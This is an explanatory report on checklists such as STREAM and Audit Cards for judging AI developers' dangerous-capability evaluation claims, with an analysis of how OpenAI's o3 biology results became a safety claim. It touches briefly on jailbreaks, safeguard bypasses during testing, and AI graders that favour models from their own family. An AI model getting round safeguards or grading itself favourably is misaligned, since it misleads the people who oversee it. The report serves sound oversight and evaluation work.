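# Due-diligence checklists for AI evaluation claims and whether they reduce overclaiming in safety reports

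## How a test result becomes a safety claim

A due-diligence checklist for AI evaluation claims is a list of questions that a developer, reviewer or regulator works through before relying on a statement that an AI model is safe. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable models for abilities that could cause serious harm, publish some of the results, and conclude from them whether a model is fit for release. Outsiders usually have only the published document to go on. Proponents of checklists worry that the conclusions go further than the tests justify.

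### Tests and model reports

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. A dangerous-capability evaluation looks for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In biology the most common format is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with automatic grading. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) looked at eight developers and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Other formats include red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, and uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to the model.

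The developer writes up the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes these reports as the public record of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) first covers whether the two models refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick them. It then summarises outside assessors' findings and discusses biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately, with a conclusion for each.

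### From score to release decision

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. To get from that score to a decision about release, a developer has to infer that the score reflects a real ability to solve problems in virology work, that this ability would help someone who wants to cause harm, and that the resulting risk is low enough, or the safeguards good enough, to go ahead. A table in OpenAI's *Deep research* system card sets out the later steps for biology. It lists helping novices create known threats as the capability of concern, more frequent bioterrorism as the associated risk, and a requirement for strong safeguards before deployment as the consequence.

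Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, traces the same path from test result to safety claim in several published reports and argues that readers can hold a developer to account only if they can reconstruct each step. Samadi also points out that a test of the model alone and a test of the model behind its filters measure different things, so a reader who sees only the second may credit the model with safety that comes from the filters.

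The first inference can fail because the score is too low. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, and small choices in elicitation change results a great deal. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples. Meta got low scores on cybersecurity tests with poor elicitation, and when other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic measured 0.21 for a model on part of RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had previously measured 0.51 for the same model, though Anthropic noted that the two figures were not directly comparable.

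A test result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance on one try becomes about a 65% chance over ten. Google DeepMind first reported a score of roughly 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability and later, allowing several attempts, about 0.72. Outsiders often cannot tell which choices a developer made. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's table of company disclosures, has several entries on such techniques that read "None mentioned" or "No tests reported".

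OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the o3 report, describing its results as a lower bound on what the models could do. A lower bound can show that a model has an ability, but to claim that the model lacks it, a developer needs an upper bound, and therefore some argument that better elicitation would not have changed the results much. Test results can also overstate ability, since a model that looks up the answers online can score well without having the skill being tested.

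Interpreting a score also requires a baseline for comparison, often the performance of human experts. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in chemistry and biology without comparing them to human performance, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger.

Even with a baseline, someone has to decide in advance which result would justify saying that a dangerous capability is absent. This result is called a rule-out condition. Failure on a test can rule out the dangerous task only if the test is easier than the task. For example, if making a pathogen requires a certain skill and the model lacks that skill, the model cannot supply it. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests on the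 earlier model o1-preview, therefore asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice. It concluded that at least one of the results did not show that the model was unable to help a novice. Ho and Berg take a compatible view of biology benchmarks in general, that a poor score is good evidence of low added risk while a high score is ambiguous.

Some published thresholds are hard to interpret. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet, and that baseline was 25%. Ho and Berg point out that this puts the threshold at 125%, which nobody can reach if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the scale's range.

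Besides a model's capability, real-world risk depends on factors that a written test leaves out, such as manual skill at the bench and access to a laboratory. Conclusions can also go beyond the system tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) move from a finding about a particular model to a statement about "AI" as a class. The audit does not cover developers' reports, so it does not show how often companies do the same.

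Overclaiming means stating a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the reported evidence supports. An overclaimed statement may still be true. For example, Stein-Perlman argues that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that the company's tests had given it no good reason to say so.

### Describing a score and declaring a model safe

Going from "the model scores 60% on this test" to "the model is safe enough to release" turns a descriptive claim into a normative one, because the second statement includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to define a safety claim as a published assertion that a highly capable model is below a threshold of concern, adequately safeguarded or suitable for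 release. It lists five main types, with invented examples.

| Claim type | Example | What outsiders typically cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a public test set | The exact prompts, the instructions to raters, the reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | The reward model and the testing pipeline |
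| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no CBRN uplift above the threshold | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of variants of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat its safeguards | The set of jailbreaks and the scoring rubric |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The method in any detail; testers were all internal |

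Three of the five examples are percentages and look descriptive. Vishwarupe and colleagues handle this with a decision rule that counts a claim as normative if it is used in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a deployment decision, the crossing of a threshold or the adequacy of a safeguard. A 94% refusal rate in a results table would not count on its own, but it would if one of those sections gave it as a reason to release the model. A reviewer therefore has to check what a number is used for as well as how the developer obtained it.

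Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that claims become less reproducible as their stakes rise. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but the researchers find almost no traceable method behind a model report's overall risk conclusion. They graded each type of claim by their own judgement, though they draw on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100. They propose disclosure tiers that would allow stronger claims only when others can inspect more of the evidence.

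### The o3 biology tests

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 is a useful example of how a test result becomes a safety claim, because the company published enough for others to check its reasoning. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. The company says it will not release such a model until it is confident it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

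OpenAI ran four biology tests. Some of the versions it tested were "helpful-only", meaning that OpenAI had trained them to answer even unsafe requests.

| Test | Content | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | Helpful-only version above 20% at every stage; OpenAI noted that the test was nearing saturation |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions on laboratory problems | Above the average human baseline of 40%, as was the older GPT-4o |
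| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions on errors planted in published protocols; 19 PhD scientists set the baseline | All versions below the experts' consensus score of 54%; only a helpful-only version with web browsing beat their median of 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to practitioners | Below the experts' consensus score of 80%, above the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of PhD experts |

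OpenAI concluded from these results that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which it considered a limited risk because such experts already know the field. It also concluded that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, reviewed the results and determined that o3 did not reach High. The framework therefore did not require a report on safeguards, although OpenAI described some anyway.

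Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, objected in June 2025 that OpenAI never explained how it got from the scores to its conclusion. OpenAI did not say how it uses test results to estimate how much a model would help a novice, or what results would change its conclusion. In this report's terms, it published neither a rule-out condition nor a falsification condition (a result that would show the conclusion to be wrong). Stein-Perlman thought the scores, if anything, suggested dangerous capability.

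His summary of the scores is somewhat too strong. He wrote that the model matches or substantially outperforms the expert baseline on the last three tests, which is true for some of the baselines but not for either consensus score. Even with these mixed results, OpenAI's inference doesn't follow. The threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, while the human comparisons measure the model alone against experts and other people. To connect the two, OpenAI would have needed a premise such as "a model that scores below the consensus of experts cannot meaningfully help a novice". That premise is doubtful, because a beginner with an adviser of middling expert quality is probably better off than a beginner without one. On the definition above, OpenAI overclaimed when it said that o3 was below High, though only mildly, given how openly it said that the threshold was close.

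No commenter under Stein-Perlman's post answered on behalf of the companies he criticised. One, writing as Noosphere89, defended demanding thresholds, arguing that current tests require little long-term memory or continuous learning, so strong scores exaggerate practical usefulness. The closest thing to a company response was OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which was published nine days after the post and does not mention the critique. In it, OpenAI repeated that o3 remained below High and conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, but did not list those assumptions.

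A claim can be true without a published explanation, and OpenAI may have had reasons it preferred not to publish. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is legitimate in this field, but they doubt that it explains all the gaps, since developers also leave out harmless details such as the range of a scale. Later evidence was fairly consistent with OpenAI's conclusion. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76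 without (6.6%).

The trial is inconclusive. So few people finished that it had little power to detect a difference, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also appeared ten months after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have relied on it. Readers could not have predicted the trial's result from the four tests that OpenAI published.

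Part of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out dangerous capability. OpenAI's evidence on o3 was also ambiguous, but it treated the model as below the threshold. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI later treated that product as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In a follow-up post, Stein-Perlman observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all now saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. For such models, the claim that needs checking is that the safeguards are good enough.

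### Reporting checklists, conduct checklists and gates

A reporting checklist lists the facts that a report must disclose. One example is STREAM, a standard for model reports on chemical and biological tests. A reviewer who checked the o3 report against such a list would have ticked several items, since OpenAI named its tests, gave the number of questions for two of them and described the 19 scientists behind one baseline. If the checklist asked which result would have counted as High, the reviewer would also have found that the report didn't say. OpenAI could have filled that gap with little effort. Stein-Perlman thought that explaining how a company interprets its results "should be easy", and that better elicitation and real accountability would take more resources.

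A conduct checklist is a list of requirements for how a test is built, run and scored. Using one here could have revealed the mismatch between a threshold about novices and baselines from experts. It could also have raised doubts about how much weight to give a test that was close to saturation, or ProtocolQA's questions, which were adapted from a public dataset that people may have discussed online. A strict checklist might have required a trial with actual novices, but Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour laboratory sessions for theirs, which is hard to fit in before every release.

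A gate is a check that a developer must pass before it publishes a claim or releases a model, with a stated consequence for failing. A reviewer at a gate could have told OpenAI to supply the missing premise or to weaken the sentence, for instance to "we judge o3 to be below High, but these tests do not rule it out". OpenAI did have an internal gate, its Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the results before release. The group allowed the conclusion, and OpenAI did not publish which scores would have led the group to reject it. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results change companies' decisions much, and if he is right, better reporting alone would not change them much either.

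## Checklists for what a safety report must disclose

STREAM v1, published in August 2025, is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Developers can use its 28 criteria, grouped in six categories, to write model reports, and outside reviewers can use them to find what a report leaves out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) states that the checklist rates the reporting and not the evaluation, so a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

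### How the researchers built STREAM

The eight authors come from organisations including METR and GovAI, a research group on AI governance. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing reports of CBRN tests. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, drawing on gaps they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They asked 23 outside experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies for comments, and changed or removed criteria that experts flagged as potentially sensitive. AI companies therefore helped shape the criteria for judging their own reports, which probably made the standard more workable but may also have made it less demanding.

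Five people then graded two recent model reports using a late draft of STREAM, to see whether different reviewers would reach similar grades. The wording was clarified afterwards, but the paper does not report how often the five agreed. Under STREAM, developers should report agreement between graders when people grade a model's answers.

A reviewer using STREAM may count only what appears in the model report itself. If the creators of a benchmark published human scores and the developer does not repeat them, the report fails the criteria on baselines. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, but under this rule a low grade does not always mean that the developer withheld information.

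Version 1 covers only benchmarks, and the authors warn that it is not sufficient for uplift trials or red-teaming, so it would not cover the Claude Opus 4 trial with the 125% threshold. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that evaluators report how they defined and recruited "novices", how much practice the participants had with AI, how the study kept the control group from using AI, and what effects the study had enough participants to detect.

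McCaslin and colleagues thought the standard would be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares published reports with the standard, version 1 was still current in October 2025 and still focused on chemical and biological benchmarks.

### The threat and the test

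The threat relevance category covers how a test relates to a danger. The developer must name the type of actor it is worried about (novices, for example), the kind of agent that actor might use and the ability the model would contribute. For full credit, it must also justify the test as a measure of that ability and mention any major limitation. These items expose reports that draw conclusions about a particular threat from a test of general biology knowledge.

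For each test, the developer must also say whether any score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must state the threshold score, explain why they chose it, and say whether they chose it before or after running the test. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer in the example treats a lower score as strong evidence against expert-level ability, because answering the questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. The developer treats a higher score as only weak evidence of that ability and a reason for more testing. OpenAI's o3 report needed a passage like this for its four biology tests.

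A developer can get full credit without naming a score if it says that the test contributed little to its safety assessment. If it says this about every test, it must explain elsewhere in the report what it based its conclusion on.

The developer also has to print one sample question and answer, redacted if necessary, and say whether the question is typical. Readers can then judge whether the test is easy enough for a low score to rule anything out.

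Nine criteria cover how the developer built and graded the test. Flaws here can make a model look weaker than it is, for example when a strict answer key rejects a correct answer because it uses different units. The developer must state the number of questions, how it picked them if it used only part of a longer test, and the format of the answers. It must also say who wrote the answer key, whether anyone checked it, and how its method differs from the one the test's designers recommended. OpenAI, for example, changed ProtocolQA from a multiple-choice test to an open-ended one. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders cannot follow them without good documentation.

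Six of the nine criteria apply only to open-ended answers, which need a grader. If the graders are people, the developer should report how many there were, their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how they settled disagreements and how closely they agreed. If the grader is another AI model, the developer should identify it, describe its instructions and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. Researchers have found that automated graders sometimes recognise models from their own family and score them more generously, which can make those models look more capable than they are.

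### Elicitation, results and baselines

STREAM has three criteria for elicitation, which help readers tell a model that lacks an ability from one that did not show it. The developer must say which version it tested and whether it released that version. It must list the safeguards that were active and describe any attempts to get around them. It should also state how many questions the model refused to answer, if any, since a refusal lowers the score without showing a lack of knowledge.

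The remaining elicitation criterion covers prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding (software that helps the model work through a task in steps). For full credit, the developer also gives details such as time limits, the data used for any fine-tuning and how it developed its prompts. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards does not always give the upper bound. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the safeguarded version scored higher, possibly because fine-tuning the other version to answer everything had damaged its performance.

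The criteria on model performance make it harder for a developer to publish only a favourable result. The developer must give suitable summary statistics, usually the mean and the maximum, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It must also say whether it repeated the test under substantially different conditions and, if so, what the results were. In one of the paper's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With additional scaffolding, higher resource limits and the best of five attempts, its average rises to 63.7%. If the 60% cut-off from the troubleshooting example applied to this test, a developer that published only the first figure would be overclaiming, because that figure would rule out the dangerous ability and the second would not.

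The paper is slightly inconsistent about what this last criterion requires. According to the main text, the developer should report results under other conditions or explain why it did not try any. According to the summary table at the back, which is meant to help reviewers, the developer should also confirm whether it has published the highest score it obtained and say whether it checked for test questions that had leaked into the training data. Two careful reviewers could therefore grade the same report differently if one used the main text and the other used the table.

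A report that compares a model with people should give their number, fields and qualifications, how the developer recruited them, their scores with a measure of uncertainty, and how much time, help and incentive they had. These details show whether "below expert level" means below leading virologists who worked hard for a bonus or below a few tired colleagues of the people who wrote the test. The second baseline would be too low and would tend to overstate the model's danger. STREAM does not require the developer to compare its model with the right people. OpenAI could have met all three of STREAM's criteria on human baselines for o3 by testing only experts, even though OpenAI's threshold concerned novices.

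If there is no human baseline, the developer must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds set by an expert panel or a comparison with earlier models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier models can hide a gradual rise in danger, because each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last.

### The conclusion

The five criteria on interpretation relate most closely to overclaiming because they concern the claim that a model is safe enough. The developer must state its conclusion about the model's capability or risk and how that conclusion affected its decisions. For full credit, it must explain which tests mattered most and what other evidence it relied on.

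The report must also state which results would have led to a higher risk rating. This falsification condition applies to the overall conclusion, whereas a rule-out condition applies to a single test. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical developer that tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five criteria are met. The criteria include scores above the average expert on two or more benchmarks and an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in what novices can do. This commitment makes it hard for the developer to move the threshold after seeing the scores.

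The other three criteria ask for context that could weaken the conclusion:

- The developer should predict how much better elicitation might improve the model in the next three to six months. If it is releasing the model's weights, it must also make a prediction for the next 12 to 24 months.
- It should say how long its staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases allowed only hours or days.
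- It should describe any notable disagreements about the results and how it dealt with them.

Under several criteria, a developer can earn credit by disclosing that it did not take a step. For example, a developer that states its falsification condition gets full credit if it adds that it did not register the condition in advance. One that never checked its automated grader can still get full credit by explaining why. This keeps the standard easy to follow, since developers have to describe what they did but don't have to run new tests. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

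### Counting and grading the criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a single evaluation. A developer answers either the three criteria for human graders or the three for automated graders, and either the three for tests with a human baseline or the two for tests without one. An open-ended test with a human baseline therefore has 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 applicable criteria. A multiple-choice test needs no graders, so it has 20 with a human baseline and 19 without one. Reviewers can compare totals for different tests only after converting them into percentages.

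The reviewer gives each criterion one of three grades.

| Grade | Points | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Not satisfied | 0 | Less than the stated minimum |
| Partially satisfied | 0.5 | All of the minimum |
| Satisfied | 1 | All of the minimum and all or most of the details for full credit |

Extra details do not make up for a missing minimum. If a report gives the number of experts in a baseline and their fields and degrees, but not how the developer recruited them, it gets half a point. If it describes recruitment at length but leaves out the number of experts, it gets nothing. The reviewer grades each test separately, except on the five interpretation criteria, which can cover all the tests at once.

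STREAM considers a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. Half points recognise partial effort but do not add up to a pass. STREAM sets no penalty for falling short, so it cannot enforce this standard on its own. Some criteria also include details that the developer must give only "where applicable", such as known problems with a test. STREAM acknowledges that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has wrongly left these out.

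### Attestation

Some of the details that STREAM asks for could help an attacker. A developer may withhold them from the public without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the model report includes that party's attestation. McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria where they expect this, but a developer may use attestation for other criteria too.

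The disclosure criteria do not specify how much an attestation must cover. If a developer withholds details of its elicitation, they call for an independent statement that the elicitation was rigorous, which is a judgement of quality. For methods of bypassing safeguards, the developer only needs to have shared the details with at least one third party. A reader therefore has to check whether the outsider merely saw the withheld material or also found it adequate.

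Developers may need attestations for some of the most important items. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorted information about AI biosafety tests into tiers for the public, trusted networks and private disclosure in its March 2025 *Issue Brief*. High-level findings, public benchmark results and limitations belong in the public tier. Fully specified threat models and the detailed interpretation of results normally go only to trusted networks. STREAM's minimum requirement for threats is less than a full threat model, so developers can often satisfy both STREAM and the brief. But a company that kept its detailed interpretation from the public would be withholding how it got from score to conclusion, which was the weakest part of OpenAI's argument about o3. Anyone providing an attestation would then have to vouch for the reasoning as well as the facts.

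STREAM also has no criterion on how the developer chose the outside party or whether it paid them.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mainly adds questions about the evaluators. An audit card is a structured record of the circumstances of an evaluation. A developer or outside tester can publish it separately or include it in a model report. It covers six features: the evaluators, what they tested, how they tested it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and its review and communication. Throughout the card, the evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

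Suppose a developer writes in a model report that outside experts found no serious risk. An audit card would show whether the experts had worked with the model's internals or only sent it prompts, whether the safeguards were on, and how many days they had. It would also show who selected and paid them, whether they had worked for the developer before, and whether a contract limited what they could publish. The claim means much less if the experts had three days with the safeguards on than if they had two months with them off. A report can meet every criterion in STREAM without disclosing most of this, because STREAM covers the affiliations of the people who wrote and graded the questions but has no criterion on the terms of outside testing.

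Audit cards also include conditions under which a result goes out of date, such as a significant update to the model. Without these conditions, people can keep citing a result after the version that the evaluators tested has been replaced.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these features, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. Average scores were highest for limitations (1.30), what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). Access and resources averaged 0.35 and integrity 0.15. Only three reports had any information on conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation selected evaluators, and it mostly concerned the people hired for human baselines. None of the reports included information on when its results would expire.

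Only three of the 20 documents earned a point for integrity, and all three were developers' reports on their own models. Developers wrote 13 of the documents, and their main conflict of interest is obvious, which might excuse part of the low score. The other seven came from METR, Apollo Research (another evaluation group) and government AI institutes, and all scored zero. The omission matters most in these seven reports, because an outside evaluator's independence makes a safety claim more credible. The scores don't show whether these evaluators were independent, because Staufer and colleagues judged only what the reports disclosed. They also concede that a three-point scale loses much of the detail.

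They found a similar gap in 21 governance documents, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two about the evaluators' access and resources. One interviewee who developed evaluations at an AI company said that reports leave out details about the evaluators because their writers are short of time or believe that the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

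Some outside evaluators have since adopted their own rules. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where two of STREAM's authors work, follows principles on independence and transparency that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its report on GPT-5.5 independently of the developer.

### Shorter forms for a wider range of models

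STREAM is demanding and covers a narrow field. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a much shorter summary for any general-purpose model. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and concluded that readers often cannot reproduce results, find and understand them, or hold anyone responsible for them. Their sample card lists the kinds of input and output and the languages tested, and gives each benchmark's metric, score and prompting style. Separate sections cover safety tests and risk assessments by outside parties.

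They filled in the card for three models and found gaps in what each developer had reported. For Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google blog post mentioned a review by the company's safety committee but gave no concrete findings or benchmarks, so they left the safety section blank. For OLMo 2, an open model, the developers had published a single average over six safety datasets, which hid its performance on individual risks. For a small Qwen3 model, the release blog reported training in 119 languages but did not make clear which ones the developers had tested.

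The sample card has no field for a human baseline, uncertainty or a conclusion about risk, so it could not have exposed the gap in OpenAI's reasoning about o3. Its main contribution is a way to dispute a claim. Dhar and colleagues want each report to link to a form for challenges, name the team that must respond and give a timetable. Confirmed errors should lead to a correction or further testing. They call the format preliminary and say that user studies still have to establish whether it is useful.

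Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a minimum for every kind of evaluator. It is one of a series of posts by members of an international network of government AI institutes. It says evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous datasets, methods of attack, and test questions that could leak into training data. As with the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the amount of detail depends on whether the reader is a member of the public, a trusted body or the developer.

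The Canadian post is particularly clear about uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The interval reflects the choice of questions, since another 100 similar questions would probably produce a different score. For a proportion p on n questions, the interval's half-width is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 7 percentage points here.

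STREAM lets the developer choose how to measure uncertainty. One of its example answers reports 47.3%, plus or minus about 5 points, from ten runs of the whole test, but does not specify whether the range reflects differences between runs or the choice of questions. On a test of 48 questions, each marked right or wrong, the choice of questions alone would give a range of about 14 points either way, and running the same questions ten times would not reduce it.

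The four forms overlap on method and differ mainly in what they ask about the people and the reasoning behind a result.

| Question | STREAM v1 | Audit Cards | EvalCards | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which threat or use is the test about? | Yes | Yes | Names the ability only | Yes |
| Which score would rule a danger out? | Yes | Asks what different scores indicate | No | No |
| How did the testers elicit performance? | In detail | Scaffolding and tools | Prompting | Settings and prompts |
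| How uncertain is the score? | Yes | General limitations | No | Yes, with confidence intervals |
| How did people do on the same test? | Yes, or a reason for the omission | No | No | No |
| Who ran the test, and do they have a conflict of interest? | Affiliations of question writers and graders | Yes | Names outside assessors | Yes |
| What access and time did outside testers have? | No | Yes | No | No |
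| What would have changed the conclusion? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How can an outsider dispute the result? | No | Yes | Yes, with a timetable | No |

Only STREAM includes a question about what would have changed the developer's conclusion, and version 1 applies it only to chemical and biological risk. A developer that claims its model is safe on cybersecurity could complete the other three forms without answering that question. It could borrow STREAM's criteria, many of which McCaslin and colleagues say would apply. But using several forms together would take more work, and Staufer and colleagues warn that thorough reporting already competes for time with the evaluation itself, especially in small organisations.

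## Checklists for whether a test was soundly built and run

A developer could report every detail listed in STREAM and still have used a test that measures the wrong thing. Conduct checklists cover the test itself, including its questions, scoring and the conditions of each run. Researchers have written several since 2024, mostly for benchmarks in general rather than for dangerous-capability evaluations.

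### Construct validity

In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model receives a real bug report from a software project and must fix the code. Hidden automatic tests then check the fix. In one item, a user reports that a machine-learning library has an option called "copy" but ignores the value the user chooses. A programmer might reasonably make the option work. However, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the hidden test passes only if the library displays a warning that the option is outdated, in the exact words the project's developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

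An item like this has low construct validity, meaning it poorly measures the ability it is meant to test. A model fails it by not guessing a sentence, which is weak evidence about its skill at fixing software. OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models could act autonomously, one of the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, so unfair items make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

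Whether a test is valid also depends on the claim it is used to support. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judged GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but wanted a clearer argument before anyone treated the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

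### Designing a benchmark

Bean and colleagues studied how researchers build benchmarks, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Keyword searches and an automated screen reduced these to 522, and 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on a random sample of 46 papers (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are approximate.

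Bean and colleagues turned the common weaknesses into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist.

| Recommendation | Example of a checklist item |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | State which aspects the test leaves out |
| Measure only that ability | Check whether the required answer format affects scores |
| Use representative questions | Sample questions from the whole range of tasks |
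| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | Compare results on the new test with those on the original |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions back for later checks |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report the uncertainty of the main scores |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures come from something other than the ability |
| Justify construct validity | Explain how the tasks and scoring follow from the definition |

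Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test's questions or answers. The item on representative questions guards against subtler mistakes. For example, a maths exam for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness", a common subject of safety tests. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not show how sound developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations are.

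Bean and colleagues do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every item. They recommend that builders publish their checklist answers in an appendix and explain each item they skipped. Researchers can also test validity directly by checking whether a benchmark's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and much less with scores on unrelated tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 benchmarks.

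*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) covers more of a benchmark's life cycle, with 46 criteria on design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Builders should, for example, involve subject experts, report scores for people and for random guessing, publish a script that reproduces the results, and name a contact person. The researchers drew the criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. They kept only those that they and the interviewees agreed on and that an outsider could check.

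BetterBench scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each of its criteria. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had the lowest average at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, averaged 11.0. Fourteen of the 24 had no repeated runs or measure of uncertainty, and 17 had no easy way to reproduce the original results.

A high BetterBench score is evidence of careful work and good documentation, but it is weak evidence of construct validity. Reuel and colleagues say that judging validity would require experts in each field and is beyond their scope. They also left resistance to gaming out of the scored criteria. They weighted every criterion equally, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the ability being tested. GPQA scored well on BetterBench, yet a Stanford HAI guide that Reuel co-wrote uses it as an example of a respected benchmark whose scores people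 cite to support inflated claims about reasoning.

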